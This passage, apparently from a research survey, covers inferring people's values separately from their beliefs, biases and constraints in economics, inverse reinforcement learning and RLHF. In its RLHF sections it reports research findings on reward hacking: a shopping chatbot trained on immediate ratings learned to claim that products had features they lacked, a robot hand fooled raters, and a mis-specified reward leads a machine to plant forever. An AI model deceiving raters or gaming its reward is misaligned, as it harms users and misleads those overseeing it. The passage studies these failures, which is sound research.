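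The other concern is that the model leaves out shortages of cash. It assumes that a rupee is worth the same to a household however much money it has, and that nothing limits what the household can pay. Mahajan and colleagues also leave out the fact that buyers got credit. They argue that this leads them to underestimate present bias, since a person who refuses even a delayed payment must care very little about later benefits. But about half of the buyers had chosen a contract that required them to pay cash on the spot for re-treatment. After six months, owners re-treated 36% of the nets sold without prepaid re-treatment, compared with 92% of those sold with two re-treatments included in the loan. Some of that gap is due to keener households choosing the prepaid contract, but some may be due to a shortage of cash, which would make the estimated present bias too strong. Re-treating a single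 net cost only 15 rupees, less than a third of a day's wage, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to fully explain the low re-treatment rate.

The estimates are also far from those of most other studies. The experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues in Nairobi implied a *β* of about 0.9, and a study of preventive health care in rural Punjab, cited by Mahajan and colleagues, found 0.37. It would be safer to treat 0.06 as a measure of how strongly these households favored the present in this setting than as a fixed trait.

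The distinction affects which policies would help. The researchers calculate that present bias added a median of 488 to 812 rupees to a household's expected malaria costs over the study. They also predict that doubling the price of re-treatment would reduce re-treatment by only about 1% among people without the prepaid contract, and conclude that small subsidies would do little. If people skip re-treatment partly because they lack cash, letting them pay later could work better than the model predicts.

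### The same mathematics in inverse reinforcement learning

AI researchers derived nearly the same equations in a different way. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues looked for the most random policy that still matched certain totals from the observed behavior. For a taxi driver, these might be miles driven, minutes on highways and left turns made. This choice avoids assuming any pattern beyond what those totals imply. The solution is the softmax rule with the same fixed point that Rust had used, and the weights on the totals form the reward function.

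Rawat and Rust show that this is equivalent to choosing the weights with the highest likelihood, because the likelihood stops rising exactly when the predicted totals equal the observed ones. In the farmer's case, the total is the number of purchases, and the outer loop raised *g* until the model predicted the recorded number.

Economists use these equations to make predictions about new conditions, whereas AI researchers more often use them to get a machine to do a task well, for which reproducing good behavior can be enough. But reproducing behavior can fail when conditions change. In an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot trained to imitate an expert failed completely when two of its legs were disabled. It learned to crawl when given a reward function designed to carry over to new conditions. The proof that their method recovers the true reward assumes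 that the result of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the state. Neither assumption holds for a farmer who faces uncertain weather and may dislike the work of spreading fertilizer.

AI methods can handle much larger problems, partly because some are model-free, meaning they don't need the probability of each possible next state. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt combine Hotz and Miller's shortcut with a reinforcement learning technique that updates the value of an action using the state that actually followed it. Enoch Kang and colleagues train two neural networks, one for the value of each action and one for the average value of what comes next. Their method still needs an anchor action with a known reward. A related approach let Lee and colleagues use the full text of chapters in their study of serialized fiction, even though nobody could have written down the probability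 of every possible next chapter.

Model-free estimators still assume rational expectations, which can cause large errors. Suppose the farmer in the dynamic example cares only about money but thinks the chance of a good year is 1 in 4. When this farmer has cash in spring, they buy fertilizer 32% of the time. In the records, half of all purchases lead to a good harvest. Even with unlimited data, a model-free estimator will put the reward for buying at about −6. Purchases in the records gain an average of 10 in money, so the farmer will appear to dislike fertilizer by an amount worth 16. An economist who asked the farmer about the odds and put the answer into the model would find no dislike.

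A researcher who knows what people believed can correct the records. Here each purchase followed by a good year should count half as much, and each one followed by a bad year one and a half times as much, which reproduces the 1 in 4 chance the farmer gave to a good year. But records of what millions of readers opened next do not include what they expected to find.

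## Building the separation into systems that learn from observed actions

A value learner that only observes people's actions has no record of what they expected. Its designers can have it infer people's beliefs along with their values, or learn the beliefs first from tasks where everyone knows the goal. They can also train it on people whose values are already known and hope that others behave the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that every option needs some assumption from outside the observed behavior. The options differ in what they assume and how that assumption could be checked.

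### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

An early method of the first kind comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They describe a person by a set of unknowns *θ*, which covers what the person values, what the person believes at the start, how noisy the person's choices are, how steeply the person discounts the future, and whether the person foresees their own changes of mind. For each possible *θ*, a program calculates how likely the observed actions would be. Bayes' rule then gives

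*P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)*

where *P(θ)* is how probable each combination seemed beforehand.

In Evans and colleagues' model, a benefit delayed by *d* periods gets a weight of 1/(1 + *kd*). With a *k* of 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55 today. This discounting produces present bias, as in the bednet study. They call people naive if they are unaware of their bias and sophisticated if they know about it.

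The main example is about choosing where to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same store was closer to her starting point, so a simple wish for donuts does not explain her route. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than the donut store, or she would not have set off for it, but not enough to resist the donuts. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store, perhaps because she knows she would give in. But if there is a closed noodle shop along her route, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

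In a third case, the same person eats donuts on two outings and goes to the cafe on one. A method that allows only for noise infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, because the two donut choices could be lapses and the cafe trip looks like a deliberate detour.

The researchers checked the model against people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the three outings, 54% (margin of error 7 points) thought the person preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split. Other participants wrote their own explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, without being told what the two women knew or liked. The three kinds of explanation they gave most often were also the three the model rated highest, and false beliefs came up more often than temptation. This is reasonable evidence that the model interprets simple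 behavior much as people do. It can't show that the model's or the participants' interpretations are correct, because the diners were invented and had no true preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had already developed a theory of human psychology called Bayesian theory of mind. It holds that people explain each other's actions by inferring the beliefs and desires behind them.

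When a farmer's dislike of fertilizer and pessimism predict the same purchases, updating by Bayes' rule leaves the relative probability of the two explanations unchanged. If the program initially assigns dislike nine times the probability of pessimism, the ratio will still be nine to one after fifty springs of purchases. The map of restaurants works better because a detour is likely under some explanations and unlikely under others. For the farmer, the designers would have to base *P(θ)* on other evidence, such as a survey of what farmers in the district believe.

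Neuroscientists have a similar method for studying animals. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that an animal that seems to act badly may be acting well given mistaken beliefs about the world. They first train neural networks to perform a task under every combination of rewards, physics and sensory noise in some range. They can then use the networks to predict how an animal with any given combination would act, and adjust the combination to make the observed actions as likely as possible. Since they can't see what the animal perceived, they average over samples of what it might have perceived.

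Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal so that they would know the right answer. In the task, "catching fireflies", a target flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the animal has to steer to it from memory, judging its own speed by how the ground seems to flow past. From 500 trials, the method closely recovered both the animal's rewards and its assumptions about the world. But the simulated animal was rational in exactly the sense the method assumes. The possible rewards and physics also varied only in a few adjustable numbers, so the method had far fewer possibilities to distinguish than if the values and beliefs had been completely unknown.

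### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate a person's beliefs before inferring the person's goal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning holds the transition probabilities at their true values and adjusts the reward function to fit the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks whose rewards they know, keep those rewards fixed, and adjust the transition probabilities until the observed actions are as likely as possible. This estimates what the person thinks each action does. For a new task with an unknown goal, they hold the transition probabilities at this estimate and adjust the reward function as usual.

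One known task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs from their actions. If the only task is to reach the top left corner of a grid, the absurd belief that every button leads there can explain any button the person presses. With many targets, the same beliefs have to explain the route to each one. The researchers also tried a second safeguard, which limits the person's beliefs about an action to results that some action could really produce.

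The same idea could help with the farmer. Suppose an experimenter offers a choice between 10 for certain at harvest and a ticket that pays 30 after a good year. The farmer presumably cares only about the money in this choice. If *σ* is 10 and the farmer picks the ticket 44% of the time, the ticket must seem worse by 2.5, so the farmer puts the chance of a good year at 1 in 4. If this farmer also buys fertilizer in 27% of springs, the dislike of fertilizer is worth 5.

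But suppose the farmer's choices about tickets are twice as noisy. Then the ticket must seem worse by 5, the belief is 1 in 6, and the farmer does not dislike fertilizer. A second ticket that pays 60 would distinguish these cases because the farmer would pick it 62% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. The calculation still assumes that money is worth as much to the farmer in a good year as in a bad one, and that the farmer has the same beliefs when choosing tickets as when choosing fertilizer.

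Reddy and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users. Some moved around a 49-cell grid with their buttons mixed up, so that the button they thought meant "left" might move them down. Others steered an object as if it had no inertia, so they kept overshooting the target. The method correctly recovered the mistaken belief about inertia, and it learned the mixed-up buttons more accurately as the number of tasks grew.

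One simulation tested whether the learned beliefs helped with inferring values. A standard method that assumed the user understood the buttons failed to learn what the user wanted. With the learned beliefs, the same method recovered the rewards accurately. The researchers also tried estimating rewards and beliefs together, without any known tasks. This did better than guessing but much worse than their own method, which learned beliefs from known tasks, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's work to explain the result.

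Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Unaided players crashed often. Their actions made more sense if they thought the game ran more slowly than it did, and the researchers used this estimate of their beliefs to build an assistant. When a player pressed a button, the assistant estimated what the player expected to happen and fired the thruster that would come closest to producing it. It did not need information about where the player was trying to land. With its help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they answered 5.25 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 without help.

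This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that it had learned the players' beliefs, which nobody measured. The assistant also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player, and the study did not compare the assistant with slowing the game down. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people might understand the real physics perfectly well but be unable to plan with it fast enough. The study did not infer any player's values either. The researchers gave every player the same goal.

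### Training on people whose values are known

These methods all need some account of how people turn values and beliefs into actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Hong and colleagues that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in this account can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred values. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the account from examples of behavior with known rewards, then using it to infer rewards from new behavior. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on the same kind of examples to infer rewards directly from behavior, without first learning the account.

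The network has two parts. The first condenses several recordings of someone's behavior into a list of numbers. The second takes this list and any state, and predicts how much reward that state would bring. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared error of these predictions on states labeled with their rewards. The labeled states need not appear in the recordings, so the designers can choose them to cover situations a machine might later reach.

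The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the predictions approach the average of the true rewards of everyone who behaves that way. They also prove that a machine acting on this average does as well as possible given the recordings. Both results require that new people behave like the people in the training data.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to move to a target, or pick up an object and carry it there. A score of 1 would mean being at the target the whole time, and 0 means being no closer on average than at the start. In one test, the demonstrator only reached toward the target and never touched the object. A new robot trained on the rewards the method inferred from these gestures scored 0.82 at carrying the object, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that treated the gestures as good attempts at the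 task scored zero or below.

In a harder test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the target. The table shows how the score depended on the amount of training data.

| Training data | Moving to the target | Carrying an object |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labeled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labeled states each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labeled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
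| True rewards | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most of the failures came from gaps in the labeled states. Where the network had seen few examples, it sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards, and the new robot learned to seek them out. A version that predicted the right action instead of the reward was much less affected. With the smallest dataset, it scored 0.70 at carrying the object. Predicting actions may therefore be the better choice if a machine only has to repeat a task under the same conditions. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer rewards when the environment is likely to change, because a robot can be retrained on the same rewards, while learned actions stay wrong until someone collects new data.

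They also ran the method on Shah and colleagues' test, in which simulated agents planned badly in various ways, such as by looking only a few steps ahead or being overconfident. For every type of agent, it recovered nearly all the achievable reward and did at least as well as the earlier two-step method, even though it had no built-in knowledge of planning.

None of these tests shows how a system performs when people stop behaving as they did in the training data, which usually happens when a constraint changes. Suppose a system trains on a district where, among farmers who always refuse fertilizer, 90% dislike it by an amount worth 20, and the other 10% don't dislike it but are short of cash. The best prediction of such a farmer's dislike is the average, 18. The system then moves to a district just hit by drought, where the proportions are reversed. The average there is 2, but the system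 still predicts 18, and the refusals won't reveal the error. If the recordings included each farmer's cash, the system could learn to treat the two kinds of refusal differently, but only because its designers already knew that cash mattered.

Training data is also hard to get. A simulator can supply the true reward for millions of states, but nobody has a dataset of farmers labeled with their true values. Schwarzer and colleagues treat learning from estimated rewards as an open problem.

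### Inferring constraints

While the methods above infer values or beliefs, inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the limits a person obeys. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains the basic procedure with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. The algorithm first plans the best route without constraints, which goes straight to the goal. The expert it observes took a detour, so the algorithm marks part of the straight route as forbidden and plans again. It repeats this until its route matches the expert's.

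Many sets of forbidden cells would produce the same detour. In the extreme case, the algorithm could forbid every cell the expert never entered. Researchers therefore usually look for the smallest set that explains the behavior.

Most of these algorithms also take the reward as known. If the straight route would have given the expert a higher reward, the algorithm can infer that something blocked it. This works for robots and cars, whose goals are often obvious. But an algorithm that assumed farmers care only about money would make the reverse of the usual mistake and attribute every refusal to a constraint, even when the farmer really does dislike fertilizer.

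Learning a constraint or a penalty makes no difference until conditions change. In an example from the survey, the shortest route earns 10 and the next shortest earns 9, but the expert always takes the second. The algorithm could conclude that the first route is forbidden, or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. If the second route then earned only 8, an agent that had learned the penalty would switch to the first, now worth 8.5 to it, while an agent that had learned the constraint would still take the second. Likewise, if fertilizer paid 100 in a good year instead of 60, the average gain would rise from 10 to 30. A farmer whose dislike of fertilizer was worth 12 would start buying it, but a farmer with only 15 in cash still would not.

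The survey presents the constraint's persistence as an advantage, and for safety rules it is. A self-driving car should keep its distance from other cars even when its passenger is in a hurry. But a farmer's lack of cash is an obstacle that a loan could remove. An algorithm that has marked buying as forbidden will keep predicting that the farmer won't buy, even after the farmer gets a loan, and an assistant built on it might never suggest the loan. A value learner needs to infer why a constraint holds, as well as where. Liu and colleagues note that most methods learn fixed constraints, though real ones often depend on conditions that change.

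Some researchers have tried to infer rewards and constraints together. There are infinitely many combinations that fit the same behavior, so each method narrows the choice with an assumption:

- Liu and Zhu assume that both the reward and the constraint are weighted sums of known features.
- Jang and colleagues choose by hand the features that could belong to the task, and treat whatever reward is left over as a constraint that applies to other tasks too.
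- Park and colleagues cut each recording into segments and assume that the person is heading for a single goal in each one.

Lindner and colleagues avoid having to know the reward by treating only mixtures of the demonstrated behavior as safe. This is cautious, but for farmers who never bought fertilizer, it would permanently rule out buying any.

The evidence for constraint inference comes mostly from simulations. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) made their driving test more realistic by using recordings of German highway traffic for the surrounding cars. Nobody knows exactly which limits the recorded drivers were obeying, so inferred limits could not be checked against the real ones. The researchers therefore imposed their own limits, trained simulated drivers to obey them, and used those drivers as the experts.

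### People who are still learning

Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing doesn't change while the machine observes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out what a machine can learn without this assumption when it observes the person's actions but not the rewards the person receives.

In their first model, they assume only that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks toward zero over time. The machine can then find out what the person likes best in each situation. In the simplest case, it guesses that the person's latest action was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses while learning.

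But the machine can't always determine how much better the best action is, or how the others rank. The proof uses a person who always takes the same action. That person may value only this action or may like every action equally, and both explanations fit the behavior perfectly. Any estimate will be badly wrong for one of them, and observing the person for longer won't help. For a farmer who never buys fertilizer, the machine could infer at most that not buying is best. It could not determine whether a discount of 1 would change the farmer's mind, or whether even a discount of 20 would fail.

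In the second model, the person chooses by the softmax rule, using reward estimates that get closer to the true values. How often the person makes an inferior choice now indicates how much worse that choice is. The machine counts how often the person has taken each action and estimates the rewards from the logarithms of the frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the machine's average error shrinks toward zero, as long as the person keeps trying every action and the machine knows how noisy the choices are. They conjecture similar guarantees for other measures of error.

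The error can shrink slowly because the machine keeps counting the early choices. Suppose a farmer with *σ* equal to 10 starts out believing that good years come 1 time in 4, and learns after ten springs that they come half the time. The farmer buys fertilizer 38% of the time at first and 73% afterward. The true gain from buying is 10, but a machine that uses the overall frequency will estimate it at about 2.2 after 20 springs and 8.3 after 100. Such a slow correction may be acceptable for a choice made every evening, such as picking a film, but not for one made once a year.

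The guarantee also requires that people eventually learn. The seaweed farmers in Indonesia had not learned the best pod size after 18 years. A farmer who can never afford fertilizer has no chance to discover what it does.

### Which methods researchers tested on real people

A convincing test would need real people's behavior, together with independent knowledge of their values. The table shows how close each test came.

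| What the method infers | Whose behavior it used | Whether the researchers knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Values, beliefs and biases together | Invented diners, whom real people also judged | No |
| Rewards and assumptions about the world, by inverse rational control | A simulated animal | Yes |
| Beliefs, then rewards | Simulated users | Yes |
| Beliefs in Lunar Lander | 12 real players | They knew the goal but not the players' beliefs |
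| Rewards, from labeled examples | Scripted robot arms and simulated planners | Yes |
| Constraints, in the highway test | Simulated drivers | Yes |

The results for people who are still learning are mathematical, with no experiments. So none of this work inferred real people's values and compared them with values known in advance. The simulations show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but simulated users make only the mistakes their programmers thought to include.

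Researchers could run the missing test in a laboratory, much as they did with the bingo cages. In a farming game, they could pay each participant for crops according to a different, secret set of prices, which would fix most of what the participant wanted. They could show some participants an unrepresentative sample of past weather, ask everyone to estimate the odds, and give some too little cash to buy every input. They would then give an algorithm only the purchases and have it infer the prices. Finally, they could lend the poorer participants money and check whether the algorithm had predicted what they would buy.

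## Allowing for beliefs when people compare AI outputs

An AI can also learn from people's judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare two outputs, such as two chatbot answers or two recordings of a robot's actions, and choose the one they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three parts. Developers collect the raters' choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

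The reward model usually assumes the softmax rule with *σ* equal to 1, so if raters choose output A over output B 73% of the time, A's score is higher by 1. But the choices don't show why raters prefer A. Suppose a chatbot drafts two pieces of advice for a farmer, one to buy fertilizer and one to save the money. A farmer who thinks one year in four is good will choose the advice to save, and the reward model will learn to favor advice against fertilizer.

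Raters can also be wrong about the output itself. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In later work, raters who lacked the time or skill to check a chatbot's answers and programs overestimated their quality.

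A rater may also like an output for what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes vegetables but thinks they are good for her, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

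### Three models of what raters compare

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that has to reach a treasure as quickly as possible. To add numbers to their example, suppose the robot starts in the second of eight cells in a row. Reaching the treasure in the eighth cell earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 1. In recording A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge. In recording B, it takes two steps right. The rater wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The rater therefore expects the robot to need one more step after A and four more after B, and prefers A.

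The simplest model assumes that raters add up the rewards within each recording. The total is −1 for A and −2 for B, so the model predicts that people will prefer A whatever they believe about the grid. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized this model in 2017, and *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work still assumes it.

Brad Knox and colleagues proposed that raters instead judge each action by its advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action available. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Inferring rewards from advantages requires knowing what the rater thinks each action leads to, and the usual assumption is that the rater is right.

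Marklund and Van Roy propose a third model, the bootstrapped return. It adds the rater's own estimate *V* of what will follow the last state:

*Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)*

The sum runs over the steps in the recording. For the mistaken rater, *V* is 9 at the left edge and 6 in the fourth cell, so A scores 8 and B scores 4. Someone who knows that the grid has walls would set *V* to 3 at the left edge, so A would score 2 and B would score 4, and they would prefer B.

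| What the machine assumes raters compare | What it infers from the mistaken rater |
|---|---|
| Reward so far | Standing at the left edge is as rewarding as standing next to the treasure |
| Advantage | Pushing against the left wall is rewarding |
| Reward so far plus the rater's estimate of what follows | Steps cost 1, the treasure is worth 10, and the rater thinks the left edge is close to it |

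The first row follows from a theorem by Marklund and colleagues. If raters compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, a machine that assumes raters judge by the reward so far will learn *V*, plus a constant, and treat it as the reward. In the second row, the machine correctly models that a step left from the edge leaves the robot where it is, and assumes that the rater knows this. It can then explain the rater's approval of the step only by assuming that the rater likes the step for its own sake.

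A machine using the third model can separate *r* from *V* because some recordings end in the same place. Suppose one robot goes straight from the second cell to the fourth, and another visits the left edge first. The rater's estimate of what follows is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the preference depends only on the penalty for the two extra steps.

Even a little of this confusion can do great harm. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an environment with three states, which can be pictured as a farm. Suppose a harvest is worth 100, a day of planting costs 1, and about 200 days pass after each harvest before planting can start again. A machine that plants and then harvests earns about 0.5 a day. But if the reward model gives planting a reward of 5, because raters liked that it leads to a harvest, the machine can score 5 a day by planting forever and never harvesting, while its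 owner loses 1 a day.

### When the third model works

Marklund and Van Roy base their model on two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses how the person ranks complete futures, including gambles between them. The second is that the person has a fixed belief, correct or not, about how the future unfolds, and prefers one recording to another exactly when they prefer the imagined future that begins with that recording.

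From these axioms they prove that some *r* and *V* together account for all the person's choices between recordings. They also prove that in any such pair, *r* ranks complete futures as the person does. A machine can therefore learn the person's values without knowing whether the person's beliefs are true.

The second axiom also requires that what happens in a recording has only a temporary effect on the imagined future. This rules out a rater who thinks that one wrong step could trap the robot in a pit forever. For such a rater, the difference between two imagined futures would grow without limit, and no finite *V* could represent it. Taken literally, the axiom also rules out people who ignore the future altogether, but Marklund and Van Roy can include them by adding an imaginary state to the model.

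They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-cell grid. One of them thought the grid wrapped around. Although the two made different choices, the method recovered the same reward function from each. It took about 15,000 comparisons of short recordings, or 600 per cell, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when *V* was large compared with the rewards, and faster when both recordings in a pair ended in the same cell.

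Those simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes. If real people judge actions by their advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models will recover their values. The model also keeps *V* fixed, but a real rater who saw the robot bump into the wall would probably stop thinking that the grid wraps around.

So far, the evidence from real raters is mainly against the model based on reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a study in which two other models fitted people's choices better. One used advantages, and the other used the change in expected reward from the start of a recording to its end, which is closely related to the bootstrapped return.

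In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about what will happen next affect choices. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, some had watched the car drive well and others had watched it crash. Those who saw the crash favored cautious driving more than those who saw the car drive well, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Seeing a crash might also make people more fearful in general, besides changing what they expect of this car.

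Such beliefs matter because the best behavior depends on what the AI can do. A short route along a cliff is best for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent that never slipped earned 7.9 points on average when the rater judged its ability correctly, but only 1.7 when the rater thought 30% of its moves were random.

### Modeling what the rater thinks they saw

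*V* accounts for a rater's beliefs about the future, but not for mistakes about what the recording shows. Lang and Forré handle such mistakes by treating the rater's approval as a response to what the rater thought had happened. If a rater approves because they mistakenly think a robot hand is holding a ball, the machine should learn that holding the ball is good.

They describe each output by the strength of its features, such as whether a program works. Let *w_i* be how much the rater likes feature *i*, *f_i* its true strength in an output, and *e_i* the strength the rater believes it has. Then

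*rating = Σ e_i w_i*  and  *true score = Σ f_i w_i*

In a smaller version of one of their examples, a rater gives a program 4 points for working and takes off 10 for a security flaw, but sometimes misses the flaw.

| Program | What it is like | What the rater sees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | 4 |
| 2 | Works but has a flaw | Works | 4 |
| 3 | Works but has a flaw | Works but has a flaw | −6 |

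Suppose the machine has ratings only for programs 1 and 2. If it assumes that the rater saw everything, it will infer that flaws don't matter. If it takes into account that the rater missed the flaw, it will infer only that working is worth 4, because the ratings fit whether a flaw is worth −10, 0 or even 10. Lang and Forré call what the ratings leave undetermined the ambiguity. Formally, it is the set of differences between the true scores and any other scores that fit the ratings.

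The rating of program 3 removes the ambiguity, because it shows that a flaw lowers a program's score by 10. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. The machine can now give program 2 its true score of −6, although the rater gave it 4. The machine can therefore learn how a rater judges flaws even if the rater misses many of them, as long as the rater notices each kind of flaw some of the time and the machine has correct information about when that happens.

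That last condition is hard to meet, since nobody has a list of everything a rater cares about and notices. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a capable AI model in place of the true features. They would represent what the rater noticed with the same model, instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or with an earlier and less capable version of it. They have not tested this, and they call matching the rater's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. If the model standing in for the rater noticed a flaw that the rater missed, the machine would again learn that flaws are harmless.

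### Asking after the consequences

Another approach is to let raters see how the AI's advice turns out before they judge it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rater who judges it immediately must predict how useful it will be, and that the AI's words influence that prediction. Training on such judgments rewards an AI for making people optimistic.

They tested this with shopping chatbots. A customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. Utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product is suitable, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

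Liang and colleagues had an AI model play the customers and compare the service at two shops. It judged either right after the conversation or after making its choice and learning whether the product met the requirement. When they trained a chatbot on the immediate judgments, it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility fell to −0.71. With the later judgments, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18.

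Two hundred people then used chatbots that the researchers had trained in these two ways. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
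| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots (first row), so immediate ratings are a poor guide here. These people tested the finished chatbots but did not supply the training judgments. In a separate check, though, the AI model's preferred shop matched that of the majority of human participants in all ten shopping scenarios.

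Simulated consequences correct false hopes about the option a person chose. They don't need to be perfectly accurate, as long as what the chatbot tells the customer cannot affect the simulation. When a smaller, less accurate model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12.

However, the customer learns nothing about the options they passed up. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on later judgments mentioned only a suitable one for $950, though another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the expensive one and found that it met the requirement, so its utility was 0.81 and the outcome did not reveal the omission. Liang and colleagues also tried showing customers the full information, which removes this problem in a simulation but is rarely possible in life.

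Luck also affects comparisons made in hindsight. Suppose farmers see a simulated harvest, then compare advice to buy fertilizer with advice to save. Good and bad years are equally likely, and buying is better by 40 in a good year and worse by 20 in a bad one. If *σ* is 10, farmers prefer the advice to buy 98% of the time after good years and 12% of the time after bad ones, or 55% overall. A reward model without data on which kind of year each farmer saw will estimate the gain from buying at about 2 instead of 10. Showing each farmer several simulated years before they choose would reduce this error.

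### Pooling raters who differ

The weather in this example is hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows the effect of hidden context when developers pool data from many raters. It describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college, where the students say whether they want to read about a grant for people with low incomes.

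Suppose 80% of the students are well off and find the information a nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth 20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2. But 80% of the choices go against it, so the reward model gives it a low score and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant. The students may all care equally about going to college but differ in whether they can pay for it, and the information scores low because most of them don't need it.

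Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins. This score doesn't reflect how much each rater gains or loses. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons alone, no matter how many are collected. If developers recorded each student's income, they could train the chatbot to mention the grant to those who need it.

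When nobody has recorded the context, developers can still detect that something is missing by using distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried it on a set of chatbot comparisons in which half the raters had chosen the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when given only the helpfulness choices, and 77% when given only the harmlessness choices. When both sets were mixed without labels, the figure fell to 53%.

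A wide range of scores is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether raters disagree about values, know different things or were careless. Developers can also use the range cautiously, ranking outputs by the low end of their scores. In the same data, on prompts designed to elicit harm, this reduced how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 25% with standard training to 13%. But caution would not help the students who need the grant. Mentioning it is worth −1 at the low end and leaving it out is worth 0, so a cautious chatbot would still leave it out.

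### What to record with each choice

Developers can collect much of the missing context when raters make their choices. They should record exactly what each rater saw, including any sources or test results, along with the time allowed and the rater's relevant expertise. If they also vary the time limit at random, they can measure how much time pressure affects the choices.

Suppose raters compare a polished but wrong answer with a plain but correct one. When they have one minute, 60% choose the polished answer, which suggests it is better by 0.4. When they have ten minutes to check, only 20% choose it, which suggests it is worse by 1.4. A few extra minutes are unlikely to have changed what the raters value, so the first figure mostly reflects mistakes they had no time to catch.

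Developers can use tasks with known answers to separate raters' mistakes from their preferences. They can ask raters which answer they prefer and, separately, which one they think is correct. A rater who prefers the wrong answer has made a mistake if they think it is correct, but if they know it is wrong, they want something other than accuracy, perhaps reassurance. Developers can also use these tasks to check how far to trust raters' stated confidence. If raters who say they are certain are right only 70% of the time, keeping only the confident choices will still leave some that rest on false beliefs.

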